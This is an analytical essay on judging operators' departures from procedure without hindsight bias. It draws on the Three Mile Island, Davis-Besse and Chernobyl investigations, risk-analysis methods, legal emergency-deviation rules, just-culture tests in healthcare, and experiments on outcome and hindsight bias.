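On 28 March 1979 the feedwater pumps stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, and the reactor shut down. A relief valve opened as it should but then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps automatically injected water into the reactor. Within minutes the operators switched off one pump and cut back the flow from another because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and about half the core later melted.

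President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate. It found that instructors had taught the operators not to let the pressuriser fill completely with water, because a full pressuriser cannot control the pressure. A rising water level therefore looked like a reason to inject less water. The level was misleading because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, so water rose there while the rest of the system was losing it. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not whether it had closed.

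There was also evidence against the operators' interpretation. The pressure was falling while the coolant temperature stayed constant, and the commission thought this should have clearly alerted them to a leak. They did not realise their mistake for more than four hours. One written procedure called for closing a backup valve (the block valve) when the relief valve's discharge pipe reached 130°F. But the pipe had been running hot for some time because of a small leak, and the operators had become so used to it that the high temperature no longer worked as a warning.

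The commissioners named inappropriate operator action as the main factor that turned a malfunction into a serious accident. They attributed that action to poor training, confusing procedures, a badly designed control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a post on the blog Atomic Insights, goes further and treats the training as the root cause. It accepts that the accident would have been trivial if the operators had left the pumps alone, but argues that they had been trained to reduce the flow when they saw those symptoms. This is a strong defence of their first response, but a weaker defence of what they did over the next few hours, when they had more evidence of a leak.

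One of those earlier incidents happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. The relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut back the emergency water. They recognised the problem after about twenty minutes and closed the block valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it had little heat to remove, and the fuel was undamaged. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same action at higher power could uncover the core, and he asked for clearer instructions to operators. The instructions had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident happened.

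The two events are not perfectly comparable, because the Davis-Besse crew knew that its reactor was at low power, which reduced the risk. But low power was not why the operators cut the flow. Both crews misread the same signal in the same way, and the company could have corrected the misunderstanding as easily after the first event as after the second. People in the industry, like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, seem to have taken too little warning from a near miss.

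### Davis-Besse loses its feedwater

At 1:35 a.m. on 9 June 1985, one of the two main feedwater pumps at Davis-Besse failed, and the reactor shut down 30 seconds later. Two steam valves then closed unnecessarily and cut off the steam that drove the other pump. This sequence comes from *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), a report by a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission team.

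An operator tried to start the auxiliary feedwater system, the backup supply, before it started automatically, as his training encouraged. He pressed the wrong two buttons in a panel of ten and shut the system off from both steam generators. The shift supervisor corrected the mistake in about a minute. By then both auxiliary pumps had shut down for running too fast, and two valves that should have reopened stayed closed, leaving the plant with no feedwater.

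The emergency procedure required the crew to begin "feed and bleed" cooling if both steam generators were dry and no feedwater was available. This means pumping water straight into the reactor and letting hot coolant out through the relief valve. The procedure defined a generator as dry if its pressure was below 960 pounds per square inch and falling, or if its water level was below 8 inches. By 1:48:51 both generators met this definition.

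The supervisor did not begin feed and bleed. Another operator had suggested it twice, and the operations superintendent had told the supervisor by telephone to prepare for it if an auxiliary pump was not supplying water within a minute. The supervisor believed that feedwater was about to return, and he was reluctant to release radioactive coolant into the containment building, which would have taken days to clean up. He told the investigators that feed and bleed was "a pretty drastic step" and that he had wanted to wait until the procedure required it.

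The supervisor had already passed that point, but apparently nobody in the control room knew. The water-level gauge ran from 0 to 250 inches, so a level of 8 inches was hard to read. No instrument in the room recorded whether the pressure was falling. A computer display could have shown both trends, but neither of its two channels was working. By his own account, the supervisor was following the procedure, so he had no reason to think about the US rule that permits departures in an emergency.

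Meanwhile, his colleagues were trying to restore the water. The assistant supervisor went to connect a small electric pump that the plant had taken out of service in January. He had to open four valves and fit fuses, at four different places. Other operators had needed 15 to 20 minutes when they walked through the job, but he took about four minutes. Water from this pump reached one generator at 1:51:30, two minutes and 39 seconds after both generators had met the definition of dry.

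Two equipment operators had run to the auxiliary pumps, breaking a company rule against running. Neither had done this job before, and they could not get the pumps working until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench. Both pumps were delivering water by 1:55. The investigators mentioned the running but did not criticise it.

### How the investigators judged the delay

The NRC team thought the crew had performed well as a group, but it also listed four noteworthy operator errors. It counted the supervisor's delay among them even though it found that the delay "did not lead to adverse consequences".

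The team used "error" to mean a mismatch with the procedure and did not treat it as proof that the supervisor was a bad operator. They explained the mismatch separately, blaming the missing display and poor instruments for the crew's failure to follow the procedure. They named the company's careless maintenance as the underlying cause of the whole event. They also expected operators at other plants to hesitate before any step that would shut a plant down for a long time, and wanted procedures to give clear instructions for such steps.

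It is harder to say whether the delay was a sound decision. Waiting a few minutes did not rule out feed and bleed, and several people were working on the pumps. The operators and managers believed they had 30 minutes before they needed to act. In a draft analysis of a total loss of feedwater at full power, Babcock & Wilcox had calculated that water would stop fully covering the core after about 37 minutes if nobody acted. It would stay covered if, at 30 minutes, the crew opened the relief valve, started one pump to add water to the reactor and started the small electric feedwater pump.

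But the 30 minutes depended on that electric pump. In every case the analysts modelled without it, acting at 30 minutes did not keep the core covered. Their assumptions were harsher than the conditions on 9 June, when the second main pump kept supplying water for several minutes after the shutdown. Even so, the supervisor could not be sure that the electric pump would start. His wait was easier to defend at three minutes than it would have been at twenty, and he would have needed to limit it.

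Another act that night relied more obviously on luck. At 1:51:18 the relief valve stuck open, and the panel again showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The plant had installed an acoustic monitor after Three Mile Island so that operators could check the valve, but it was seven feet away and the operator did not look at it. He closed the block valve as a precaution after 24 seconds and reopened it about two minutes later, still without checking the monitor. "Fortunately", the investigators wrote, the relief valve had closed by itself in the meantime.

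The team described closing the block valve as proper and did not include reopening it among the four errors. If the relief valve had still been open, reopening the block valve would have restarted the leak, and critics would probably have compared it to Three Mile Island. The case suggests that investigators can more easily criticise a lucky act when they have a written step to compare it with. It is not clear evidence of outcome bias, since the team cited no rule against what the operator did.

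The crew also reported the event according to how it had ended. Under the plant's emergency plan, a total loss of feedwater was a "site area emergency", the second most serious class. By the time the supervisor turned to the plan, the feedwater was back, so he declared an "unusual event", the least serious class. The plan had no instructions for an emergency that had already passed. The investigators objected that the commission had not learned how serious the event had been.

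The table compares this delay with the operators' action at Three Mile Island.

| | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Davis-Besse, 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Cut back emergency water that was already flowing | Held off a cooling method that nobody had started |
| What the crew knew | Did not realise that coolant was escaping | Knew that all feedwater was gone, but not that both generators counted as dry |
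| Guidance | Training against filling the pressuriser, and confusing procedures | A definite threshold, but poor instruments for reading it |
| Other remedies | None under way for the leak, which the crew had not recognised | Colleagues were restoring three pumps |
| Duration | Hours | Less than three minutes past the threshold |
| Result | Severe damage to the core | No major damage |

Outcome bias is not needed to explain a harsher verdict on Three Mile Island than on Davis-Besse, because the operators' conduct and the information they had were so different. The Davis-Besse supervisor knew what the problem was and had a remedy on the way. He also faced a form of Dekker's double bind. If his crew had released radioactive coolant minutes before the pumps came back, it might have had to explain why it had not waited.

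### Chernobyl and its two reports

After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the official verdict on the operators changed while the outcome stayed the same. The crew had been testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held a review meeting in Vienna that August. Its advisory group on nuclear safety, INSAG, then wrote a report now known as INSAG-1, which the agency attached to its *Post-Accident Review Meeting* (1986).

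INSAG-1 blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", along with features of the reactor. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, the report was based on the official Soviet position, which the chemist Valery Legasov had presented in Vienna. INSAG therefore relied on the Soviet government's account of what the rules had been.

In 1991, a commission under the Soviet state safety regulator and a second group of Soviet specialists each re-examined the Chernobyl accident. INSAG used both reports in its 1992 revision, INSAG-7, which changed the case against the operators on several points.

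| Charge in 1986 | Position in 1992 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat | Withdrawn as a violation | No rule at the time prohibited it |
| Blocking the automatic shutdown that follows the loss of both turbines | Withdrawn as a violation | The procedures allowed this at low power |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling system | No longer treated as a cause | It did not affect how the accident developed |
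| Running with too few control rods in the core | Still a breach, but with a different meaning | The operators had no prompt reading and did not know the main danger |

The last charge concerns the "operating reactivity margin". Control rods absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. The margin expresses how much absorbing capacity the operators have in the core, as a number of rods. According to an article in Nuclear Engineering International, operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue below 26 rods and had to shut the reactor down below 15. Staff at Chernobyl and similar plants thought the rule was for controlling how power was distributed through the core.

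The rule also protected against a much worse danger, that the emergency shutdown button could itself set off a power surge. When most of the rods were out of the core, inserting them all at once could briefly increase the power, because each rod had a graphite section that displaced water at the bottom of the core as it moved down.

Calculations from the plant's records put the margin at eight rods 70 seconds before an operator pressed the button. According to another article in Nuclear Engineering International, the operators would not have known this because the computer took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate the margin. Chornobyl NPP's web page *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that the designers had provided no instrument to show operators the margin and no automatic shutdown if it fell too low.

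These facts about the rules and the reactor were already true before the test began. Even if the test had gone smoothly, no rule would have prohibited running below 700 megawatts. The change from INSAG-1 to INSAG-7 was therefore a correction of the evidence. It would have been an outcome effect if, for example, INSAG had become more lenient because fewer people had died than it expected, without learning anything new about what the operators did or knew.

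The new facts also affected the verdict in different ways. Learning that a rule did not exist removes the accusation that someone broke it, although running at low power could still have been unwise. Learning that the design had a hidden danger does not change the fact that operators broke a rule, but it does change the judgment of how much they could have foreseen. They could still have been more cautious, because a reading that is at least ten minutes old is a reason to stay well clear of the limit.

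INSAG did not clear the operators, and it stood by its general conclusions about the causes, according to IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), a summary of the revision. The NRC has also called serious procedure violations a key factor in the accident. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer and senior officer that night, served four years in prison. In *How it was* (1991), by contrast, he attributed the accident entirely to the design. After the revision appeared, he argued in *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995) that it was still inaccurate. He had an obvious interest in blaming the design, though the revision had moved some way towards his position.

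Some of the responsibility also belonged to people outside the control room. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers reports that the plant's managers wrote a plan to disable most of the emergency shutdown systems and sent it to the government regulator in January 1986. They heard nothing back and took the silence as approval. The article still calls these acts "extraordinary violations". But an operator's decision to switch off a safety system is easier to understand if it was a step in an approved test plan than if he acted on his own initiative, much as Pearson's decision was easier to understand because he believed someone had cleared his flight.

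### How risk analysts label the same acts

Investigators start from an event and ask what went wrong. Human reliability analysts instead estimate in advance how likely operators are to fail at a task, so that engineers can include those failures in a model of the whole plant. NRC (2000) describes one of their methods, ATHEANA ("A Technique for Human Event Analysis").

ATHEANA defines an unsafe action as one that plant staff take inappropriately, or fail to take when needed, and that leaves the plant less safe. An error of commission is a failure that results from an overt unsafe action that changes the state of the plant's equipment for the worse. Standard examples are stopping safety-injection pumps, closing valves and blocking automatic start signals.

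Both definitions depend on the effect on the plant, not on whether the operator broke a rule or whether anybody came to harm. Cutting back the emergency water counts as an error of commission at Three Mile Island and at Davis-Besse in 1977, although only the Three Mile Island core melted. Pressing the wrong buttons at Davis-Besse in 1985 also counts, because it blocked the backup supply. The delay in starting feed and bleed is less clear. The NRC's investigators called it an error because the plant had already passed the procedure's threshold, but a risk analyst would want to know whether the crew still had time to save the core, and would not count a three-minute delay as a failure if the model allowed 30 minutes.

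A crew can do an excellent job and still commit what analysts class as an error. On 3 July 1992, a crew at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska dealt with a small loss of coolant. One review complimented the crew's teamwork, but analysts also identified a "classical" error of commission. The error had almost no effect, and the analysts wanted to know under what conditions the same act would have had a large one.

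ATHEANA's designers did not want the label to imply blame. They recognised that an operator who takes an unsafe action may be doing what seems right at the time, and built the method around "error-forcing contexts", the combinations of plant conditions and other pressures that make a mistake likely. Reviewers advising the NRC welcomed this shift "away from a focus on 'human error'", but thought the method's probability calculations still needed significant development.

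David Woods, Erik Hollnagel and Richard Cook, an American physician who studied failures in complex systems, object to the word "error" for much the same reason that Hollnagel and his co-authors object to "violation". Nothing in the act itself distinguishes it from what people do when things go well. Observers attach the label afterwards, when they know the outcome, and may then stop asking why the act made sense to the person who did it. Cook described everything practitioners do as a gamble, and observed that people notice this after accidents but seldom after successes. Hollnagel added that "error" can refer to a cause, an action or a result, so two people who use the word may mean different things.

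The objection is convincing against an investigator who calls an act an error only because harm followed. It is weaker against a risk model, because the analyst defines the failure before anything happens. Engineers need that definition to calculate the probability of failure. Suppose crews face a stuck relief valve 1,000 times and wrongly cut the emergency water 50 times. In 45 of those cases someone closes the block valve in time, and in the other five the core is damaged.

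| Step in the model | Failure defined by its effect on the plant | Failure counted only after damage |
|---|---|---|
| Crew wrongly cuts the water | 50 in 1,000, or 5% | 5 in 1,000, or 0.5% |
| Nobody closes the block valve in time | 10% | 10% |
| Calculated chance of core damage | 0.5% | 0.05% |

The true rate of damage is 0.5%. An analyst who records a failure only when damage occurs has already accounted for the rescues. Accounting for them again in the next step makes the estimate ten times too low. Categories based on the effect on the plant avoid this double counting.

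Methods such as ATHEANA do not remove hindsight altogether. ATHEANA's developers used analyses of serious past events to decide which failures to search for first, so they may have learned less about contexts in which similar acts had done no harm. The analyst may also know things about the plant that an operator did not. An analyst who understands the control rods knows that pressing the shutdown button at Chernobyl was dangerous, but the crew knew it as the normal way to make the reactor safe.

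An unsafe action can be a sound decision. If an operator shuts off one of two cooling pumps because it is on fire, the plant has less cooling, but leaving the pump running might have destroyed both. An analyst may need to record the lost pump whatever the reason. An employer would have to find out what the operator knew about the fire and what else he could have done before using that record against him.

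## Legal and workplace standards for judging a departure by what was known

Some regulators already have rules for judging a departure by the situation the operator faced. The most detailed one applies to American nuclear plants. Each plant's licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and the steps staff must take if certain systems fail. Until the 1980s, the regulations allowed no departures from these terms. NRC (1982) proposed an exception because operators were reluctant to break the terms of their licence even when safety required it. At Three Mile Island, for example, the crew needed to shut off tanks that use pressurised nitrogen to push water into the reactor, so that the nitrogen would not reach the core. Nobody had foreseen this need during licensing, and the technical specifications prohibited shutting off the tanks.

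The NRC adopted the exception in 1983 as 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y). *Facility licensee requirements*, a parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the same conditions. A licensee may depart from its licence only in an emergency, when the action is reasonable and immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and when no adequate action that complies with the licence is "immediately apparent". A licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure before it happens.

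None of these conditions refers to the result. The words "immediately apparent" also give the crew some protection against hindsight, because finding a compliant alternative after three months of investigation does not show that anyone could have seen it from the control room. The word "needed" gives less protection, because an investigator may later learn that the danger would have passed by itself. But a crew can be wrong about the need and still be within the rule, since NRC expected to disagree with some departures after reviewing them and planned to take enforcement action only if the plant's action was unreasonable in the circumstances.

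The approval condition involves a second person in the decision before anyone knows the outcome. Victor Gilinsky, one of the commissioners, wanted a senior operator to decide because he understood that ordinary operators had no training in the reasons for the technical specifications. NRC chose not to require its own staff to agree, partly because NRC staff at the plant might not be qualified to judge. According to NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), a draft notice, the decision passes to more senior managers if they are available. These managers do not need an operator's licence or a licensed operator's agreement, so whoever makes the final decision may know less about the reactor than the senior operator Gilinsky had in mind.

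The rule does not apply when a plant has time to get its licence changed. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate arrangement for some cases that are not emergencies. If complying would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, NRC can agree not to enforce the requirement, so it judges the departure before the outcome is known.

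### Pilots and ships

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (14 CFR 91.3) allows a captain to deviate from the general flight rules as far as required by an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action. The captain does not need prior approval but must send a written report if the regulator requests one. A captain who departs from an air traffic control clearance must also tell the controllers as soon as possible, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

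Captain Pearson's take-off with blank fuel gauges would fail this test, because there was no emergency until the engines stopped. An emergency also does not excuse every departure from procedure made during it. For example, a fire that forces a captain to descend through another aircraft's airspace does not justify ignoring an unrelated rule.

Rule 2(b) of the 1972 international collision regulations for ships, as printed in the Irish Statute Book, requires "due regard" to special circumstances that may make a departure from the rules "necessary to avoid immediate danger". Under Rule 2(a), following the rules does not excuse a crew for neglecting a precaution that good seamanship or the circumstances required. A ship's master can therefore be at fault either for departing from the rules unnecessarily or for following them when the circumstances required something else. This resembles Dekker's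 double bind, except that the regulations provide a standard for deciding between departure and compliance.

In *With Eyes Open into the Jaws of Death*, Bozzi (2024) examines how courts have applied this standard, mainly under Rule 17. When two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way and the other must keep its course and speed. The ship that keeps its course may act once it is apparent that the other is not giving way, and must act when the other ship alone can no longer prevent a collision. Although the rule merely permits action at the earlier stage, courts have treated it as a duty and faulted ships that waited too long.

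In August 2020 two ships, the *FMG Sydney* and the *MSC Apollo*, collided off Tianjin, China. The *Apollo* should have kept clear, but its side argued that the *Sydney* could have prevented the collision by turning to port. The English court held that this was not enough to justify such a turn, because Rule 17 required the *Sydney* not to turn to port for a ship on its port side if circumstances allowed. The court's nautical advisers thought the only evasive action open to the *Sydney* was a hard turn to starboard, which it had made. The court judged the *Sydney* by what its crew faced, which protected a ship that had followed the rules even though another course might have worked better. Bozzi also reports the principle that a ship is not liable merely because a departure from the rules failed, if the mariner reasonably judged that it would prevent a collision.

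| | Nuclear plants | Aircraft | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a departure is allowed | In an emergency | In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | In special circumstances involving immediate danger |
| Limit on the departure | Reasonable and immediately needed to protect the public | As far as the emergency requires | Necessary to avoid the danger |
| Compliant alternatives | No adequate one is immediately apparent | No separate condition | No separate condition |
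| Approval beforehand | Licensed senior operator or a superior | None | None |

### Police force and hindsight

American courts use a similar standard when someone accuses the police of excessive force. In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a long queue and hurried out, which a police officer found suspicious. The officer stopped the car. Graham suffered several injuries, including a broken foot, while officers held him, before they learned that nothing had happened at the shop.

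The Supreme Court held that a court must judge an officer's use of force from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, "rather than with the 20/20 vision of hindsight". Relevant circumstances include how serious the suspected crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. The officer's motives do not count. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had used a different test, and did not itself decide whether the officers had acted reasonably.

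A decision can be reasonable in this sense without being sound. Two reasonable officers might choose differently on the same facts, and one might choose the worse option without breaking the law. The nuclear rule also allows for reasonable mistakes. Investigators judging whether a departure was the better choice therefore have to consider more than whether it was legally reasonable.

A court can exclude hindsight and still look beyond the last few seconds. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that had confined judges to the moment when an officer felt threatened, and held that earlier events can matter. Similarly, a fair review of the Air Transat fuel leak has to cover the crew's decision to open the fuel valve without reading the checklist, as well as the glide to Lajes, which was the only sensible course once both engines had failed.

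### Tests for employers

Employers have to judge many departures that never reach a court, and several have adopted tests for doing so. James Reason, a British psychologist, made two of these widely known in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). The substitution test, which he took from Neil Johnston, has three steps:

1. Imagine replacing the person with someone from the same line of work who has comparable qualifications and experience.
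2. Set out the events as they unfolded and as they appeared to the people involved at the time.
3. Ask whether the replacement would probably have behaved differently. If not, blaming the individual has little purpose.

A manager can also ask the person's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have done the same. The result depends on how many have to be unsure. Suppose 30% of comparable nurses would admit they might have made a certain departure, but only 20% would if they knew the patient had died. Suppose also that a manager asks five of these nurses at random.

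| Standard for passing the test | Chance of passing, outcome unknown | Chance of passing, death known |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five might have done the same | 83% | 67% |
| At least three of the five might have done the same | 16% | 6% |

In this invented example, the choice of standard affects the judgment much more than the death does. A hospital that has not chosen a standard in advance could pick the stricter one after a death without noticing.

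The test also measures how common a choice is rather than how good it is. If a whole ward skips a safety check, a nurse who skips it will pass. An unusually skilled captain who departs from a procedure for an excellent reason might fail because few colleagues would have thought of that reason. The test is better for preventing one person from being blamed for what most people do than for identifying sound departures.

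Reason's culpability decision tree puts the substitution test into a longer sequence:

1. If the person intended both the act and the harm, the case is one of sabotage or something similar.
2. If the person had taken an unauthorised drug, the reviewer considers whether a medical condition explains it.
3. If the person knowingly broke a safe operating procedure, the reviewer asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was, the label is "possible reckless violation". If it was not, the organisation induced the violation.
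4. If the person did not knowingly break a procedure, the reviewer applies the substitution test. Someone who fails it may have been negligent, unless poor training, selection or inexperience explains the mistake.
5. Someone who passes is blameless, but may need training or counselling if they have a history of unsafe acts.

A deliberate departure leaves the main sequence at step 3, so the reviewer never applies the substitution test to it. The verdict depends on what "correct" means. A procedure can be correct for most flights but more dangerous than departing from it in the situation a particular crew faces. If "correct" means correct in that situation, the reviewer clears the crew. If it means correct in general, the reviewer labels a sound departure a "possible reckless violation", and only the word "possible" allows for further review.

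David Marx, an American engineer who has advised airlines and hospitals, divides conduct into three kinds. Human error is an unintended slip or mistake. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk when the person does not recognise the risk or wrongly thinks it justified. Reckless behaviour is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Marx recommends consoling people after an error, coaching them after at-risk behaviour and punishing recklessness, whatever the harm. None of the three labels fits a sound departure from procedure, so a manager who has only these labels has to misclassify it. The operator chose to depart, so it was not a slip, and the risk was justified, so it was neither at-risk nor reckless behaviour.

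In 2025, NHS England issued *Being Fair*, a tool for supporting staff after a patient-safety incident. It followed *A Just Culture Guide* (2018), which set out five tests for deciding whether an incident called for action against an individual. The reviewer first asked whether the person had intended harm, whether ill health or substance misuse was involved, and whether they had knowingly departed from a workable protocol in routine use. The last two were a substitution test, which also covered gaps in training and supervision, and a question about mitigating circumstances. Unlike Reason's tree, the 2018 guide applied the substitution test to people who had knowingly departed from a protocol.

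### One departure through five tests

The earlier example of the nurse who gave a second dose an hour early shows how the 2018 tests might work. Her patient was getting worse and the doctor on call did not answer. Suppose she rang twice, read the chart, and wrote down the time and her reasons. The record of what she knew is complete, and it is the same whether the patient recovers or has a rare reaction and dies.

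| Test | Likely reading if the patient recovers | How the death can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Did she intend harm? | No | Very little, since the notes record her reasons |
| Was she ill or impaired? | No sign of it | Reviewers may search harder for signs of fatigue |
| Was the protocol workable, and did she knowingly depart from it? | She did, but an hour's wait was not workable for this patient | Reviewers may think waiting was workable, because they now see the early dose as more dangerous |
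| Would comparable nurses have done the same? | Some would | Colleagues may be less willing to say so |
| Were there mitigating circumstances? | The doctor did not answer | Reviewers may ask why she did not ring somebody else |

The death should not change any of these answers, because the file already shows what the nurse knew. The third test seems most open to hindsight, because "workable" has no fixed meaning. A reviewer can say in both versions that the nurse knowingly broke the protocol, but has to estimate how risky waiting would have been. The substitution test is also open to hindsight, as the replication of the heart-operation experiment suggested.

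The outcome can also affect whether anyone applies the tests. If the patient recovers, the ward may never open a review or question the nurse. Lea and colleagues found a similar pattern in how important people thought it was to investigate. A hospital could apply all five tests perfectly and still treat the two outcomes differently if it applies them only when the patient does not recover.

### How consistently people apply the labels

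The tests are of limited use if reviewers with the same facts choose different labels. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short comic-style videos based on real incidents to 449 people in Spain. Of these, 318 were healthcare professionals or managers, and 131 were journalists, patient representatives and other people with some public influence. Participants in each session watched two of the seven videos. They received definitions of honest error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour, then classified each act on their own before any discussion.

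In one video, a nursing assistant prepares a resident's medicine incorrectly, and somebody gives it to the wrong resident. Most participants (56%) called the incorrect preparation an honest error, while 73% called giving it to the wrong person at-risk behaviour. Their comments suggest they distinguished a slip from failing to make an available check.

Across all the videos, 1,264 of the 2,610 usable judgements (48.4%) matched the researchers' reference classification.

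| Reference classification | Judgements | Participants chose honest error | Participants chose at-risk | Participants chose reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 1,125 | 543 (48%) | 415 (37%) | 167 (15%) |
| At-risk behaviour | 1,307 | 316 (24%) | 601 (46%) | 390 (30%) |
| Reckless behaviour | 178 | 16 (9%) | 42 (24%) | 120 (67%) |

Someone who called every act at-risk without watching the videos would have matched the reference 50.1% of the time, slightly more often than the participants did. Participants would have matched it about 37% of the time if they had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions, so their judgements were only a little better than chance.

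The professional who supplied each incident suggested a reference classification, which the researchers compared with the judgements of 60 other professionals in a pilot. Three researchers settled any disagreements by consensus. Lorenzo and colleagues describe the result as a reference for analysis, not an externally validated standard. A participant who disagreed with it may have had the better argument, so the 48.4% figure measures agreement with the researchers rather than correctness.

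Lorenzo and colleagues emphasise that agreement was highest for reckless behaviour, at 67%. The same table is less reassuring for someone accused, because the reference agreed with only 120 (18%) of the 677 acts that participants called reckless. This is partly because the researchers had classified few acts as reckless. Even so, a hospital that disciplined people for reckless behaviour would have done so after 26% of all the judgements if it followed the participants, and after 7% if it followed the reference.

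Some participants also seem to have called conduct "reckless" when it was merely unprofessional, even though they had been given a definition of the term. Their written reasons included a lack of empathy and a failure to protect confidentiality, and many called a refusal to help a colleague reckless. These may be serious faults, but they do not necessarily involve consciously disregarding a substantial risk.

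The researchers also could not use 366 judgements, mostly blanks. About half of the primary care professionals gave no usable answer for three acts in a video about a family doctor's consultation, including prescribing the same drug again without reviewing the patient's history. If unusable answers count as failures to match, agreement falls to 42%.

The study probably understated how often people would agree in practice, because the researchers deliberately chose acts near the boundaries between categories and excluded people who had served on formal patient-safety or just-culture committees. An experienced panel that could discuss the case might agree more often. But the participants did not have to face a bereaved family, and the researchers left out fatal outcomes to keep severity from dominating the judgements. Since they did not vary the outcomes, their results cannot show how much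 a death would have added to the disagreement.

### Who decides where the line falls

Dekker made the main objection to these tests in *Just Culture: Who Gets to Draw the Line?* (2009). Somebody with authority has to decide whether to call an act "at-risk" or "reckless", because the act itself doesn't settle the question. That person may be a manager whose own decisions contributed to the incident, as when Air Canada disciplined its pilots before anyone had examined the airline's training. Calling the procedure a test can make the manager's judgment look like a finding of fact. Dekker therefore thinks an organisation should pay less attention to where the line between acceptable and unacceptable acts is, and more to who draws it and what protection the accused person has.

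The Spanish results support part of this objection. If the boundary were plain to anyone who knew the definitions, people who watched the same video should have agreed more often. The NRC acknowledged a similar gap when it proposed its emergency rule. The draft gave little guidance on which situations qualified and no standards for deciding when to punish a plant, so the commissioners asked for comments on both.

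Defenders of the tests can reply that someone has to decide anyway. Without a test, a manager can still discipline a nurse but does not have to explain which facts mattered. With one, the nurse can object that the manager never established whether the protocol was workable, or asked only colleagues who already knew about the death. Some cases can also be clear even if the boundary is vague. The Spanish study does not show how well people agree on clear cases, because its videos included few of them by design.

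The reply also allows a practical answer to Dekker's question. An organisation can give the decision to people who had no part in the incident, including some who do the same job as the operator. It can also set the standard for the substitution test in advance. The decision would still require judgement, but a manager would find it harder to change the standard after learning the outcome.

Some reformers prefer a restorative approach, in which patients, families and staff discuss who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it. This may do more to repair trust than a label would. The hospital would still have to decide whether the nurse can continue to give drugs without supervision, and she would have an interest in knowing the grounds for that decision.

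## Experiments on making judges disregard the outcome

Courts, regulators and hospitals ask reviewers to judge a departure from procedure by how things looked at the time. Reviewers who agree with this principle may still be unable to follow it, so psychologists and legal scholars have tested several ways to help people disregard the outcome, beginning with simply telling them to.

### Warnings about hindsight

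Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a new drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 to watch the bridge through the winter, when no boats used the river, and raise it if a flood threatened. A flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

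One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire an operator. The other two heard the same evidence at a trial, where they learned that the city had not hired one and that a barge and blocks of ice had jammed under the bridge in its first winter, causing a flood that damaged a bakery. The judge told both trial groups to estimate the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it decided. He also warned one group that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked its members to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently.

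| Group | Thought the operator was worth paying for |
|---|---|
| Before the decision | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| After the flood | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| After the flood, with the warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most people who knew about the flood condemned a choice that three-quarters of the first group would have made. The warning made no detectable difference, but each group had only about 25 people, so the margin of error was roughly 27 percentage points either way. The warning could have halved the gap without being detected.

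Other studies make a large effect unlikely. Kamin and Rachlinski list earlier experiments in which researchers failed to reduce the bias by urging people to try harder, paying them for unbiased answers or telling them about it. Motavalli and Nestel (2016), in *Complexity in simulation-based education*, also concluded that simply knowing about hindsight bias has not been shown to reduce it.

Learning of the flood probably changed so many verdicts because the case was borderline. According to the testimony, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, and a retired inspector thought boats had broken loose four or five times in 40 years. These rates are between 8% and 13% a year, so a small rise in someone's estimate could push it above the 10% threshold. Kamin and Rachlinski also concede that the first group may have underestimated the danger. If so, the city's choice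 would be a mistake, but one that most people in its position would have made.

### Giving reasons for a different outcome

Kamin and Rachlinski suspected that their warning failed because it did not require the students to do anything. The students could agree that things might have turned out differently without thinking of how. The experiments that had succeeded required people to state reasons.

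Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses. They told some participants which diagnosis was correct and asked them what probability they would have given each diagnosis without knowing this. Hindsight bias was less common, but not absent, among those who first had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be right, so the paper's title overstates the result.

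Roese and Vohs (2012) explain that considering alternative explanations might help because someone with hindsight bias tends to settle on one explanation of what happened and neglect other reasonable ones. Having to consider the others makes the first less convincing. Motavalli and Nestel call considering alternatives the only strategy that has consistently reduced the bias. They advise reviewers to stop at two or three alternatives, because people who struggle to think of a fourth may take the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was inevitable.

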